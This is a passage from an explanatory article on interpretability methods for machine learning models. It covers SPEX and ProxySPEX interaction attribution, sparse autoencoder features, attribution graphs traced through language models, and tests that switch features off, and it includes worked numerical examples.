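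The SPEX papers call this share of explained variance, measured on random masks, faithfulness, and it can be negative. If an analyst starts from 2 and adds the Shapley value of each word kept, the prediction for either word alone is 4 when the true score is −2. The faithfulness is then −0.64, worse than always predicting the average. SHAP values also scored below zero in SPEX's tests on real text. These low scores don't make SHAP values wrong, because they divide the difference in score between the full prompt and the empty one and are not meant to predict the score for every mask.

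### How ProxySPEX uses boosted trees

A review of 256 words has about 10⁷⁷ groups of words, too many to compute a coefficient for each. SPEX relies on nearly all the coefficients being close to zero. It chooses which inputs to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over noisy channels. It can handle about 1,000 inputs, but finding groups of up to five among 100 inputs takes about 20,000 runs of the model.

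Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs by about a factor of ten. Their method has four steps:

1. Mask the prompt at random, keeping about half of the inputs each time, and record the model's output.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees that predict the output from the masks.
3. Extract the Fourier coefficients from the trees and keep the largest.
4. Re-estimate these coefficients by regression on the same data, if cross-validation shows that this helps.

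For n inputs, the tests used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) runs. That is 4,096 to 16,384 runs for a review of 256 words, and 768 to 3,072 for a document that the analyst divides into 64 sentences.

Trees suit this task because important groups tend to contain smaller important groups, so a tree can find a smaller group with one split and extend it with the next. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one member from an important group left a group that was still important more than 80% of the time on average. The trees did poorly when Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from groups of five with no smaller important groups inside them, because greedy trees choose each split only by its immediate gain.

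The third step uses the trees' structure and leaf values but ignores their gain. A tree for the four scores above might split on "never" first, for a gain of 4, and then on "fails" in both branches, for gains of 8 and 32. As with fever and cough, the two words play identical roles, but "fails" would get 40 of the total gain of 44.

The Fourier calculation works upward from the leaves. At each split, the average of the two sides gives the coefficients of groups without the split word, and half their difference gives those of groups with it. Where "never" is masked, the leaves are 2 and −2, so the average is 0 and half the difference is 2. Where "never" is kept, the leaves are −2 and 6, which give 2 and −4. The split on "never" then combines them:

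constant: (0 + 2)/2 = 1

never: (0 − 2)/2 = −1

fails: (2 − 4)/2 = −1

both: (2 + 4)/2 = 3

A tree that started with "fails" would give the same four numbers. Multiplying their squares by the number of rows, four, gives 4 for each word and 36 for the pair. These add up to 44, as the gains do, but the part that needs both words is credited to the pair. Gain's other main weakness hardly arises here, because every column is a yes-or-no input with one possible split.

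About 200 coefficients were as faithful as the full set on movie reviews and captioned images. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a regression that gives each input one weight and pushes small weights to zero. As the number of runs grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after LASSO had stopped. The models were fairly small, with at most 8 billion parameters. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets, and that researchers still find complex combinations of words hard to interpret. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) keeps the boosted trees but computes interaction scores directly from them, without Fourier coefficients.

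Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX identified a group of four words that together contributed to the error: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle. An analyst could check this by telling the same story with a different vehicle and switch.

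Masking has the same drawback as shuffling. A review with half its words missing is unlike the text the model normally receives, so the scores partly reflect how the model handles damaged text.

The same procedure also works on parts of the model. Butler and colleagues treated each of 96 attention heads, the components that move information between words, as a column and switched off random subsets. The target was the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. The 5,000 runs took about two and a half hours. Using the results to choose which heads to remove reduced accuracy less than using LASSO did.

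### Features inside the network

An attention head has no obvious meaning, and neither does a single unit in a layer, which usually responds to many unrelated things. To find components that are easier to interpret, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's output as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They call these directions features, and many correspond to something a person can recognize. One public example for a small language model uses 16 of its 32,768 features at each word.

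A feature has the same definition for every image or sentence, so a global ranking makes sense again. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) come closest to a gain-style list in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*. They extracted 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of an image classifier. The class scores are weighted sums of this layer's outputs, so a feature's contribution to a score is its value times a fixed weight. Its importance is the average size of this contribution over many images. By the end of training, the most important features were mostly simple ones, such as those for color, which a linear model could already read from early layers. Complex features, such as those for whiskers or insect legs, mattered less.

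This ranking is output-based, like the average absolute SHAP value. It is easy to compute only because the features are at the end of the network. Features in earlier layers affect the output through many later ones.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trace these effects through a language model. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the calculations of a layer instead of just rewriting its output. They then replace those layers with the transcoder's features. For one prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed and add a correction wherever the imitation is inexact. The result gives the same output as the original model on that prompt, and the effect of one feature on the next is linear:

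edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The edges entering a feature add up to its input, so they account for all of that input at every step. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but are not themselves explained.

To score a feature's influence on the answer, the method ignores the signs of the edges, scales those entering each node to sum to 1, multiplies the edges along each path from the feature to the answer, and adds up the results. If one feature supplies 60% of the input to a second feature, which supplies half of the input to the answer, the first feature's influence along this path is 30%. If it also supplies 10% of the answer's input directly, its total influence is 40%. Each path counts toward the influence of every feature on it, so the influences of all the features can add up to more than 100%.

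Their graph for the prompt "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has two main routes. One works out the approximate size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. To test the graph, they reversed the sign of the features for the digit 6, a stronger change than switching them off. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place, while the approximate size was unaffected. Suppressing the features for the digit 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92.

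### Coverage

A graph can only rank the features that the transcoder has learned. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model without corrections, its most likely next word matched that of the original 18-layer model on 50% of prompts. The original model had answered all of these prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on easier text.

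Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. The completeness score is more lenient and averages the share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error. It is unrelated to the completeness property that requires scores to add up. A representative graph by Ameisen and colleagues scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best of four designs reached 0.617 and 0.902 on 100 prompts, but the models differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 such layers in an image generator without corrections, and the generator still produced qualitatively the same images.

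Some of the cases behind these averages were complete failures. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

Holding attention fixed also leaves the attention patterns themselves unexplained. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this prediction, but not why the model attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* also traces the causes of attention, but without a replacement model.

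### Switching features off

The direct test of a feature's importance is to set it to zero, run the model again and see what changes. This is like removing an input without retraining, but it is done inside the model. Ameisen and colleagues found that one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model. The predicted and actual changes still pointed in similar directions one layer later, but the errors grew considerably over the following layers.

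*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) identifies one source of error in attribution graphs. Many sparse autoencoders keep only the features with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. Switching off one feature changes the scores in the next layer, which can activate a feature that was just below the cutoff. On five public pairs of autoencoders for small models, this changed the selection in 74% to 89% of cases. An ordinary attribution graph assumes that the selection stays the same, so, like a saliency map on a flat region, it extends a local slope past a point where the behavior changes.

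For one pair, the ordinary graph had a median error of 0.739, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Applying the cutoff again after the predicted change reduced the error to 0.121. But the corrected graph was worse at predicting how the model's output would change, at least in a test on matching verbs to subjects. Li attributes this to the features that enter or leave the selection, which together imply a larger change than the model undergoes.

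Experiments that switch off features need a control, because any damage to a network may lower its performance. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) removed sets of features selected for particular tasks and compared them with random sets of similar activity. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, by 4.3 to 82.1 points. In the weakest case, accuracy was 95.7%, against 98.3% after removing random features, so much of the drop was not specific to the selected set. In another, accuracy was 76.5% after removing 25 selected features and 93.4% after removing random ones.

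Researchers often choose sparse autoencoder features by how much more active they are on one kind of prompt than another, which takes less computation than switching each one off. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that the effect of switching off a feature also includes a positive or negative term that average activity omits. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) adds that even when a learned direction matches a real concept perfectly, the autoencoder can fail to activate it when the concept is present.

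In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) test the ranking while learning it. At each training step, their method picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked parts of the model and replaces the others with their values from a different prompt. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. The parts can be attention heads, single units or sparse autoencoder features. On a public benchmark for finding important parts, the method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next best. They warn that this score has no upper limit and favors large sets of parts, so they also report a measure that rewards small sets. The method learns one ranking from many examples of a task, so it is global within that task, but it doesn't assign each part a share of a total.

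### Which of gain's properties return

| Property of gain | Parts of one prompt | Internal features |
|---|---|---|
| Free after training | No, often thousands of runs per prompt | No, usually a second network to train |
| In units of loss | Only if the recorded output is a loss or accuracy | Only if the test measures loss or accuracy |
| Sums to the total | Yes for the fitted model, roughly for the real one | Yes for the edges into each feature, no for influence on the answer |
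| One score per named variable | Yes, but for one prompt only | Only after someone names the features |

The second column recovers the names but loses the global list. The third can recover the global list, but someone has to label each feature by studying its examples. Ameisen and colleagues mislabeled some features even for addition, where they could check every possible sum. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts derive the final circuit from the graph.

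Features can also be too narrow to rank well. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because different features covered different contexts, and larger dictionaries divided concepts even more finely. In a global ranking, these narrow features would split the credit as copied columns do. The analyst therefore has to group them first, which Ameisen and colleagues still do by hand.
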